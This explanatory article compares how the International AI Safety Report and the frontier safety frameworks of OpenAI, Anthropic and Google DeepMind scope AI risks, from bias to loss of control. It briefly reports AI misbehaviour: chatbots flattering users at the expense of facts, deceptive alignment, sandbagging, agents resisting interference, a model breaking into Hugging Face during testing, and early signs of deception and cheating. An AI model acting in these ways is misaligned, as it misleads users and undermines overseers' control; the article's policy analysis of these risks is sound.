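# How the International AI Safety Report classifies AI risks, from bias to loss of control

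## From the Bletchley summit to the interim report, 2023 to 2024

The International AI Safety Report surveys published research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what such AI can do, what harm it may cause and what technical methods exist to reduce that harm. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which the UK government published in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired it, with advice from a panel representing 30 countries, the United Nations and the European Union. The report's scope is controversial because it puts bias, job losses, privacy and environmental harm in the same scheme as biological weapons and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

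The controversy is older than the report. By the autumn of 2023 two loose camps were arguing over what "AI safety" ought to cover.

The present-harms camp would give priority to harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation. Its best argument is that the evidence for these harms is stronger than the evidence for extreme risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, warned that a definition of safety built mainly on extreme risks would in practice put every existing AI system outside international governance. It said money and attention would then go to speculative problems, despite overwhelming evidence that current systems can do significant harm and often already do. Andrew Strait, an associate director at the institute, also objected to "frontier" as a "moving-target term", as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Safety Summit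 Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Four AI companies had defined frontier models as those that exceed the most capable models in existence, so the frontier moves with every release and no product already on the market falls within it. Other critics suspected the companies of using the term to postpone regulation of what they were already selling.

The severe-risk camp would prioritise catastrophic or existential risks from advanced AI. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim report, laid out the reasoning. AI companies want to build agents, systems that plan and pursue goals with little human oversight. Developers cannot yet make sure that an AI system pursues the goals they intend, and a more capable system may find more unintended ways to meet its objective. Economic pressure favours handing decisions to such systems anyway. Experts disagree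 sharply about whether loss of control would follow, but some would prepare for it even if it is unlikely, because the harm would be so great. Another reason not to wait for proof is that prevention might require basic technical progress, and nobody knows how long that would take. UKTN's *The AI Safety Summit was a success* (2023), a guest column in the British technology press, cited warnings about the dangers from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

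### The mandate from Bletchley Park

The UK government convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, with a focus close to the severe-risk camp's concerns. In its introduction to the summit, it named two focus areas: misuse, such as a bad actor using AI to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control. It said it did not mean to minimise other harms and pointed to work on them elsewhere, including at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Council of Europe. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, took the scope to exclude bias, misinformation, discrimination and job losses.

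The UK government's own preparatory paper, *Frontier AI*, was less strict. The government summarised the dangers in the paper as misuse, social harms and loss of control. Bengio, Arvind Narayanan and Paul Christiano sat on the expert panel that reviewed it. Narayanan and Christiano later became senior advisers to the interim report.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the first day, offered some support to each camp. The signatories listed human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy among the matters that needed attention, and called all of them critically important. They also described "particular safety risks" at the frontier, which they attributed to intentional misuse and unintended problems of control. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology,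 and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Their definition of the frontier covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones of the time. It therefore included the best existing systems, which answers part of Strait's objection.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing. They disagreed about which risks should come first, and many wanted current harms tackled as urgently as frontier risks. One roundtable, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, used the severe-risk camp's vocabulary to describe societal risks. The UK government's published summary of the discussion (2023) calls those of known frontier AI "an existential threat to democracy".

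This led to the commission for a scientific report, and the UK, as chair, set the terms on 2 November in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Bengio was to lead a group of academics who would summarise the best existing research on frontier AI, produce no new material and make no policy recommendations. The statement's "narrowly defined scope" limited the report to frontier models but did not specify which of their risks to cover, so the report could still include biased hiring decisions, provided that a frontier model made them.

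Under the UK government's procedural rules of February 2024, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), reports should aim to be comprehensive about the risks of whatever systems were in scope. The chair made the final decisions on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Members of the advisory panel could record disagreements in a footnote or an appendix, but they had no veto.

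### The interim report of May 2024

The interim report appeared on 17 May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, with contributions from 75 experts. Bengio and his co-writers replaced the term "frontier AI" with "general-purpose AI". They defined a general-purpose model as one that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. A system, meaning a model together with the software around it, counts as general-purpose if it is based on such a model or on a specialised model derived from one. The tasks may all lie in one field, so a model that handles many problems in structural biology qualifies. The report concentrated on AI at least as capable as the most advanced models of the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3. It also warned readers not to confuse general-purpose AI with artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people at almost all cognitive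 tasks.

The interim report excluded autonomous weapons and narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones. It cited lack of time as a reason, and added that general-purpose AI was advancing fastest and that its risks were less well understood. It acknowledged that narrow AI can also pose significant risks in medicine, banking and other fields.

The interim report defined risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, a definition common in safety engineering. This covers both frequent harms of moderate size and improbable harms of enormous size, so people concerned about one kind cannot exclude the other on principle. The report gave no formula for combining probability and severity, and it did not rank the risks. It stated that researchers had no agreed method for estimating the likelihood of loss of control.

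The interim report listed thirteen risks in three categories. Malicious use, or harm that someone deliberately causes with AI, covered scams and fake pornographic images, disinformation, cyber attacks and the misuse of biology. Malfunctions, or unintended harm from AI that fails or misbehaves, covered products that do not work as users expect, bias, and loss of control. Systemic risks, or broad harms from widespread deployment, covered effects on jobs, the gap between countries that develop AI and those that do not, market concentration, environmental harm, privacy and copyright.

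The interim report of May 2024 grouped bias with loss of control because nobody intends either one, but the evidence for the two was very different. For bias, the report cited documented cases, including racial bias in commercial facial recognition, software that underestimated the medical needs of patients from marginalised groups, and systems that disadvantaged older job seekers. Much of this evidence came from narrow AI, which the section covered because there was so much research on it. For loss of control, the report described broad agreement that existing systems lacked the capabilities to pose the risk. Its evidence of future danger came from some early experiments and from mathematical models in which many idealised agents resist interference and accumulate resources. The report noted that most of the models assume a randomly chosen goal, whereas real developers have considerable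 influence over their systems' goals. It also noted that an irreversible loss of control need not be a catastrophe, since computer viruses have spread irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet.

The sections on bias and loss of control both include the finding that chatbots trained on human ratings tend to agree with the user at the expense of the facts, because agreement earns better ratings. In the bias section, this is an example of human feedback distorting a model's output, while in the loss of control section it is an example of a system satisfying its objective in a way its designers did not want. This overlap gives some technical justification for putting both risks in one category, though a flattering chatbot is very different from an AI system that nobody can switch off.

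The interim report also lists cross-cutting risk factors, conditions that raise the probability or severity of several risks at once. Seven are technical. For instance, developers understand little of how their models work internally, and a fault in a popular model can reach millions of users almost immediately. Four are societal: competition that weakens the incentive to spend on safety, regulation that lags behind the technology, a lack of transparency that makes liability hard to establish, and the difficulty of tracking how people train and use the models. These factors matter to both camps because a company that rushes a model to market may skip tests for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities.

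### First objections

The appendix of differing views contains two notes, both by Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, who represented Ireland on the advisory panel. He had publicly supported the project, and before publication he told the Business Post, in *UK-led AI risk report will avoid 'late scramble' on safety*, that the report would offer policymakers "broad" guidance. In his first note he called its general tone "excessively negative". He feared that readers might conclude the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice. In his second note he asked for later editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and to include the range of possible regulation. He also saw the absence of human rights assessments before a system is built or deployed as a significant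 omission.

Only the second note is about scope, and it argues for more attention to society and rights. The complaint about tone is harder to assess. The interim report says repeatedly that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, as Seoighe acknowledged. But it deliberately covers risks and leaves out most benefits, so it would seem bleak even if every sentence in it were fair.

Other contributors emphasized present harms without objecting to the rest. In the UK government's press release, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* (2024), Schaake called on public leaders to reduce present-day harms such as bias and disinformation while preparing for more powerful systems. No panel member complained in the appendix that the writers had played down severe risks. The closest thing to an early comment from the severe-risk camp came from Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement that called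 reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In a post on his website, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), he described the document as taking "a broad view on AI safety", from biases to loss of control. He urged societies to act as soon as possible because nobody knows when AI will reach human level. He had written in his chair's note that he wanted more on the global AI divide and the environment in the next edition.

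### A proposal for two reports

Three months later, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) called the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of risks from advanced AI, but criticised it as narrow. The paper drew on a July workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative. It objected that the report covered only general-purpose AI, a small part of AI, and so left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect societies on a large scale. The report also left out benefits, which the paper said many governments care about at least as much as risks. The paper also criticised the process for involving only a few dozen countries, mostly rich ones, under procedures that the UK had set alone.

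Bengio called the scope "broad" and the Carnegie and Oxford Martin authors called it "narrow", but the two descriptions are compatible. He was describing the range of harms, while they were looking mainly at the range of systems and at the omission of AI's benefits. For example, facial recognition was out of scope as a technology, yet the section on bias cited research on it.

Pouget and colleagues saw problems with both a narrow and a broad report. A report confined to advanced AI implicitly ranks those risks first, which would frustrate governments that mainly fear missing out on the technology. Pouget and colleagues put many low-income countries, China and France in this group. Without these governments, the findings might lead to little joint action. A broader report takes longer and leaves more to disagree about, and countries such as the UK and the United States may worry that it dilutes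 the discussion of risk. Securing political support can cause similar problems. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, government representatives approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This gives the findings authority in 195 countries, but a full cycle typically takes five to seven years, which is too slow for AI, and critics have accused the panel of softening its predictions for the sake of compromise.

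They proposed dividing the work. The United Nations would run a broad assessment of risks and benefits, which scientists and member states would write together over several years. Independent academics would produce a separate report on advanced AI at least once a year, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions. The annual report would resemble the UK-led one but would include more countries and have a permanent host. It could still cover bias and job losses caused by advanced AI.

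Finding a host was the weak point. The new network of national AI safety institutes had technical talent but few members, and China was not among them. The OECD had long experience of producing annual expert reports but was seen as a club of rich nations. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was more inclusive, but its funding was less certain. The paper recommended formal links between the two reports but advised against tying the publication of one to the other, because a delay at the UN could then hold up the scientific report. It also suggested continuing the UK-led process after the Paris summit of February 2025 until something could replace it. The UN created its own scientific panel in August 2025 after two years of negotiation, according to *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (Global Observatory,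 2025).

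## How the AI companies' safety frameworks draw a narrower line

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. These frameworks cover far fewer risks than the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition, in January 2025, kept the interim report's three categories and 13 risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all limit their frameworks to severe harm, though each sets its own threshold. None of the three covers bias, unreliable products, job losses, privacy, copyright or environmental harm.

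### What a framework commits a company to do

OpenAI describes the procedure in the most detail. For each capability OpenAI tracks, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a threat model, which describes how the capability could lead to severe harm, and sets thresholds based on that model. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use connected equipment to engineer or synthesise a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement.

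OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release. The company runs such tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to find out what a determined attacker could extract. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations. The company promises not to release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified safeguards that are good enough.

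This procedure depends on testing what a model can do before it has harmed anyone. It suits biological weapons, where the aim is to prevent even a first attack. It is less suitable for bias or job losses, which depend heavily on who uses a model and for what.

### From the first versions to those of 2026

The oldest of the three frameworks is the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Anthropic (2023) published six weeks before the Bletchley summit. In the second version, released in October 2024, Anthropic required stronger safeguards for models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carry out AI research autonomously. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026).

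The ninth version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and has four thresholds. The first two are helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The third concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, making a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth is automating research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research, and one way its models could cross the threshold is by replacing its entire research staff at a competitive cost.

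Anthropic limits its safety framework to catastrophic risk, meaning the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The framework has no separate threshold for cyber attacks and no longer has one for nuclear and radiological weapons.

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, covered catastrophic risks in four tracked categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy (OpenAI, 2023). The version that replaced it in April 2025 has "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most", according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its three tracked categories are cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement, which was previously part of autonomy. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of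 research categories, which it studies but has not yet set thresholds for. That list also includes autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use), but persuasion is in neither list.

OpenAI may soon change that framework again. It announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, after finding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and after another model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating under the existing framework. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on "a framework to codify" its new training practices. In November, OpenAI's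 *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at each stage of a model's life, but the rewritten framework does not appear to have come out by early December. The events that led to the rewrite concern hacking and monitoring, so there is little reason to expect it to cover bias or job losses.

Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, the same day as the interim report. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In February 2025 the company added an approach to deceptive alignment, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control. The third version, published in September 2025, expanded the treatment of misalignment and added harmful manipulation, the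 misuse of a model to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
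- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale of the definition.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those perpetrators using existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once when it happens, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

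A biological attack meets all five criteria. OpenAI implies this by tracking the category, although it does not argue each point separately. The pathway is a novice getting expert help, which the five-stage tests measure. OpenAI estimates that a new pathogen could kill millions. The comparison with the tools of 2021 shows what is new, and an epidemic leaves little time for a remedy.

OpenAI's framework contains no such verdict on bias or job losses, so the following is inferred from its wording. If a country's hospitals used a general-purpose model to decide which patients get extra care, and the model underestimated the needs of some ethnic groups, thousands of people could die over the years. Bias can therefore arguably pass the tests of plausibility and severity. Researchers can measure it, though test scores are a poor guide to the number of deaths. It would probably fail the novelty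 test, because hospitals had software with this fault before 2021, and the interim report cited research on it. It would probably also fail the fifth criterion, because the harm accumulates over many decisions and a hospital can correct or withdraw the system, though too late for patients who have already died.

Job losses come closer to meeting OpenAI's criteria than one might expect. If AI put five million people out of work and each lost $50,000 a year, the lost earnings would come to $250 billion in the first year, which is within OpenAI's range for severe harm. It is unclear whether OpenAI would count these losses as economic damage, because employers would save money and customers might pay less. The pathway is plausible, and the harm is arguably net new, because the tools of 2021 could not replace that much office work at low cost. The harm is harder to measure. A test can show that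 a model does an accountant's tasks, but wages, regulation and customers' preferences also affect whether accountants lose their jobs. The main obstacle is the fifth criterion, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Job losses would normally spread over months or years, and governments have imperfect remedies, such as unemployment benefits and retraining.

On this reading, a harm can cause enormous loss of life or money and still fall outside the framework because it is slow or has precedents.

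### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Researchers at Google DeepMind gave a different set of reasons for a narrow scope in the same month. Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, considered only harms serious enough to significantly harm humanity. They divided the sources of such harms into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes.
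- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will. For instance, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

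Misuse corresponds closely to the report's malicious use. The report's malfunctions are split between two categories, with loss of control mostly under misalignment, and unreliability and most bias under mistakes. Bengio and colleagues group these risks together because no person intends the harm, whereas Shah and colleagues separate them by what the AI system knows. Structural risks resemble the report's systemic risks. Job losses fit this category well, but copyright infringement and data leaks fit it less closely because a single developer may well be at fault.

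Shah and colleagues proposed technical measures only for misuse and misalignment. They left out mistakes because they expected ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to reduce them as it does in other industries, and because they thought mistakes were much less likely to cause severe harm. They left out structural risks because each may need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that no AI developer can create alone.

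These are good reasons for dividing up the work, but they are little help in judging which harms are worst. A power cut is equally bad whether an AI system causes it by mistake or on purpose. The reason for leaving out structural risks is also a reason for someone else to study them, as the International AI Safety Report does.

### The 13 risks in the three frameworks

The table compares the report's risks with the frameworks of OpenAI (April 2025), Anthropic (July 2026) and Google DeepMind (September 2025). "Yes" means the company has a threshold for at least the most severe form of the risk.

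| Risk in the report | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious use** | | | |
| Scams and other fake content that harms individuals | No | No | No |
| Manipulation of public opinion | No (dropped in 2025) | No | Yes |
| Cyber attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Biological and chemical attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Malfunctions** | | | |
| Unreliability | No | No | No |
| Bias | No | No | No |
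| Loss of control | Partly, through self-improvement | Yes | Yes |
| **Systemic risks** | | | |
| Job losses | No | No | No |
| Global AI divide | No | No | No |
| Market concentration | No | No | No |
| Environmental harm | No | No | No |
| Privacy | No | No | No |
| Copyright | No | No | No |

The frameworks cover most of the malicious uses but almost none of the other risks. Among malfunctions, they cover only loss of control. They cover no systemic risks, although Anthropic comes close with its threshold for automated research, which it justifies partly by the danger of rapid changes in the global balance of power.

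In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document with a wider scope, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. It covers cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also sets a much lower threshold for harm, and includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. OpenAI calls these risks "systemic", which is a legal term here. The report also uses the word for risks to jobs and the environment, which the legal definition does not cover. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

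A "No" in the table does not mean that a company ignores the risk. The report surveys evidence and commits nobody to anything, so adding a risk costs its writers some pages. A company that adds a risk to its framework may have to delay a product. The companies handle most ordinary harms in other documents:

- Anthropic refers readers to its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and to its research on societal impacts.
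- OpenAI has a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, as well as a privacy policy. It has also published a study of bias, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*.
- In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) takes up the transition for workers, deepfakes and energy.
- Google has a Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy.

### Should the frameworks be broader?

The companies argue for a narrower line mainly because it lets them focus. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic says it wants to limit its policy to the central measures against catastrophe rather than expand it "to address every obligation we face". A safety team that had to test for 13 risks before every release might test for all of them badly, and the pressure to release would probably favour the tests that were easiest to pass.

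A narrow promise is also easier to check. An outsider can ask whether a model helps novices make a pathogen and whether OpenAI released it without safeguards. A promise not to release models that cause excessive unemployment would be nearly impossible to apply, since the company would have to forecast how employers would behave. The company could also do little about the unemployment, whereas it can train a model to refuse to help with weapons and can block users who seek such help.

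The companies' other documents, however, are weaker substitutes for a safety framework than they look. A usage policy mainly restricts customers, and a policy agenda mainly calls on governments to act. Neither normally specifies a level of bias or job loss at which the company would withhold a model. If only severe harms can stop a release, the company is likely to put its launch date ahead of addressing other harms. The Ada Lovelace Institute has a similar but broader concern about definitions of safety built on extreme risks.

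Requiring risks to be measurable also has a drawback for severe risks, because the dangers that are hardest to measure may be the ones that most need early work. OpenAI's research categories partly answer this objection, but the company did not include persuasion among them in April 2025. It argued that many of the problems persuasion poses need society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not meet its criteria, but did not say which ones. It said it would rely instead on its ban on using its products for political campaigning and on investigations of influence operations. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

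Some of the sharpest criticism came from people worried about catastrophe. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) agreed that society must deal with many aspects of persuasion. But he pointed to the Critical threshold in OpenAI's first version, which described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He argued that no response by society could cope with such a model, and that a company should track the danger long before it becomes a problem. It is uncertain whether such a model is possible, but his objection is still strong because the original threshold was meant for future models, so the weakness of existing ones is no reason to stop testing.

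Other critics cared more about what the framework required than how many harms it covered. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) said he thought the new version was clearly better than the old one, partly because it dealt with misaligned models used inside the company. But he called it "totally inadequate" on misalignment, and said it was not much of a commitment because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

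The commitments have exceptions, too. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must announce the change, keep its protection better than the rival's and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only with the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and said that it could not commit to following the recommendations if other companies did not. It argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. Such exceptions weaken the case for a narrow list of risks, which rests largely on the idea that a short list allows firm promises.

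Later events also count against OpenAI's decision on persuasion. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation five months afterwards, so at least one competitor thought it could set one. OpenAI tentatively brought manipulation back in its legal framework of May 2026. The framework defines capability tiers for cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation, which OpenAI still thinks is best handled by monitoring models after release.

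## Reactions to the report and the narrower 2026 edition

The UK government published the first full International AI Safety Report on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before an international AI summit in Paris. Its contributors included both researchers who study AI's present harms and people who worry about loss of control. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) credits 96 experts. The writers included Deborah Raji, whose research exposed bias in commercial facial recognition, and Emma Strubell, who measured how much energy it takes to train language models. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned that AI could escape human control, and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". Arvind Narayanan, another senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the report's writers, had together written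 *AI Snake Oil*, a book about the risks and hype surrounding AI.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation reviewed the text, as did Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI is listed as a reviewer for 2026 but not for 2025. The secretariat also thanked Andrew Strait, who had criticised the Bletchley summit's focus on "frontier" AI.

According to its disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. The contributors wrote that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major".

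### Comments on the 2025 edition

Kapoor discussed the finished report with his university a month after it came out. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) quotes him as valuing it for showing a consensus among experts with "wildly different opinions". He also thought it helpful to set out where experts disagree, since those areas often need more research. Kapoor had led the section on open models, which anyone can download and modify, so he was not a neutral judge of the report.

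Kapoor's praise is still of some interest because he is sceptical of much of the severe-risk camp's case. He complained in the same interview that the wider debate had moved from evidence-based safety to speculation about existential risk. He wanted researchers to ask how much danger AI adds to what people can already do with existing technology, similar to OpenAI's requirement that a harm be "net new". He gave the example of a 2023 class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which showed that a language model could help someone create a biological weapon, and said that Wikipedia contained all the same information. His point was reasonable for the models of 2023 but is weaker now. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second edition that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful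 help.

Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish panel member who had called the interim report "excessively negative", was milder about the full one. He told Silicon Republic, in *‘The stakes are high’*, that it acknowledged AI's potential benefits, though covering them was not its main purpose. The Guardian's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* (Milmo, 2025) called the report wide-ranging and noted that opinion on the risk of human extinction varied.

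It is less clear what the two camps thought of the finished text. Hinton and Russell may have thought it gave too much space to ordinary harms, and Raji and Strubell may have thought it gave too much to loss of control, but their work on the report is not evidence of either view. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has long dismissed talk of an existential threat from AI, but general opinions like this are not assessments of the report.

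### Paris, London and Washington

The French and British ministers responsible for AI wrote in their joint foreword that the report laid the foundation for important discussions at the Paris summit in February 2025. But Alistair Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, wrote in *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report* that the report was supposed to inform the summit and that this "didn't happen".

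Setting out his government's policy, US vice president J.D. Vance told the summit that restricting AI's development would unfairly benefit incumbents and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He was criticising regulation rather than the report, which doesn't recommend any. Kapoor thought Vance was partly pushing back against the idea that making AI safer means shutting it down, but warned that companies will take more risks with their products if governments explicitly disavow safety.

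The US and the UK declined to sign the summit's declaration. Courtney Lang explained on a Lawfare podcast that the British government felt the declaration lacked critical guidance on global AI governance. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the summit as a major shift in global AI policy and notes that the EU also backed away from its strictest proposals. The G7 countries also scaled back their safety concerns in favour of messages about prosperity, according to an analysis in Lawfare.

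A few days after the summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute provides part of the report's secretariat, but the announcement concerned the institute's own research, and Bengio had written in his January foreword that the UK had agreed to give the report's writers complete independence. The next edition dropped bias, but there is no evidence that the government asked for this.

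The US withdrew its backing from the second edition. Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce represented the country on the advisory panel in 2025, but the 2026 panel has no American member. Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The reason is unknown, and the Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment. In September 2025, the US had told the UN Security Council that it strongly opposed all multilateral AI governance, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Declining to sign is consistent with that position, but it is unclear whether the US also objected to anything in the report itself. American academics continued to write for the report and advise on it.

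### What the 2026 edition left out

The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, before a summit in Delhi. In his foreword, Bengio wrote that he and his colleagues had narrowed the scope "following extensive consultation", but he did not say whom they had consulted. The new edition focuses on emerging risks, defined as those that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI's capabilities. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the issues that the 2025 edition addressed but the new one does not. The global AI divide and market concentration also no longer have their own sections.

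The 2026 edition keeps the three categories. The table shows each category's page count in both editions and its share of all pages on specific risks.

| Category | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 26 pages (30%) | 26 pages (51%) |
| Malfunctions | 22 pages (25%) | 13 pages (25%) |
| Systemic risks | 39 pages (45%) | 12 pages (24%) |

Systemic risks went from the largest category in the 2025 edition to the smallest in the 2026 edition. The category now has only a section on the labour market and a new one on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make their own informed choices. The 2025 edition had devoted 11 pages to the environment, more than to any other single risk. The section on loss of control also shrank, from ten pages to eight. Malicious use grew most as a share of the report because it stayed the same length while the rest became shorter.

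The narrower list is closer to the lists in the companies' safety frameworks, but it still includes unreliability and job losses, for which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no thresholds. It also does not separate present harms from future ones. Bengio and colleagues point out that some emerging risks already cause documented harm, and they kept scams, blackmail and fake intimate images on the list.

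One of the two reasons the 2026 edition gives for narrowing its scope is that emerging risks are so uncertain that rigorous analysis of them is especially valuable. This is a fairly good reason for leaving out bias, which researchers had been documenting for years. It is a weaker one for leaving out the environment, because AI's energy use depends partly on how the most advanced systems develop. Bengio made this connection himself in January 2025, when he listed energy use, alongside loss of control and jobs, among the issues to which the strong test results OpenAI had announced for its o3 model were relevant.

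The other reason for narrowing the report was to complement work elsewhere, particularly by the UN's new scientific panel. Bengio and colleagues cited the Bletchley Declaration in support, since its signatories had distinguished frontier risks from AI's wider effects. This makes sense as a long-term plan. But the UN panel did not publish its first report until five months later, so policymakers at the Delhi summit had no up-to-date international assessment of the topics the 2026 edition had dropped.

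Raji and Strubell, specialists in two of those topics, are no longer among the contributors. Little can be concluded from their absence, because 15 of the 28 members of the 2025 writing group did not write for the new edition. Kapoor did write for it, and Narayanan, Nelson, Hinton and Russell remained senior advisers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which warned in 2023 against defining safety mainly by extreme risks, reviewed the text again. Its warning applies only partly to the new scope, which includes several harms that are far from extreme.

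### Reactions to the 2026 edition

People who read only the press could easily have missed the change. Computer Weekly (2026) listed the environment among the threats the new edition covers. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published for the launch, described the report as covering "the full range of risks" from general-purpose AI and did not mention that the range had narrowed.

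In that interview, Bengio said that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that researchers were now seeing early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models. He also worried that the media and the public were overlooking AI's effects on power, including its use to create monopolies or to help politicians entrench themselves against their opponents. The 2026 edition itself does not include the 2025 edition's section on market concentration.

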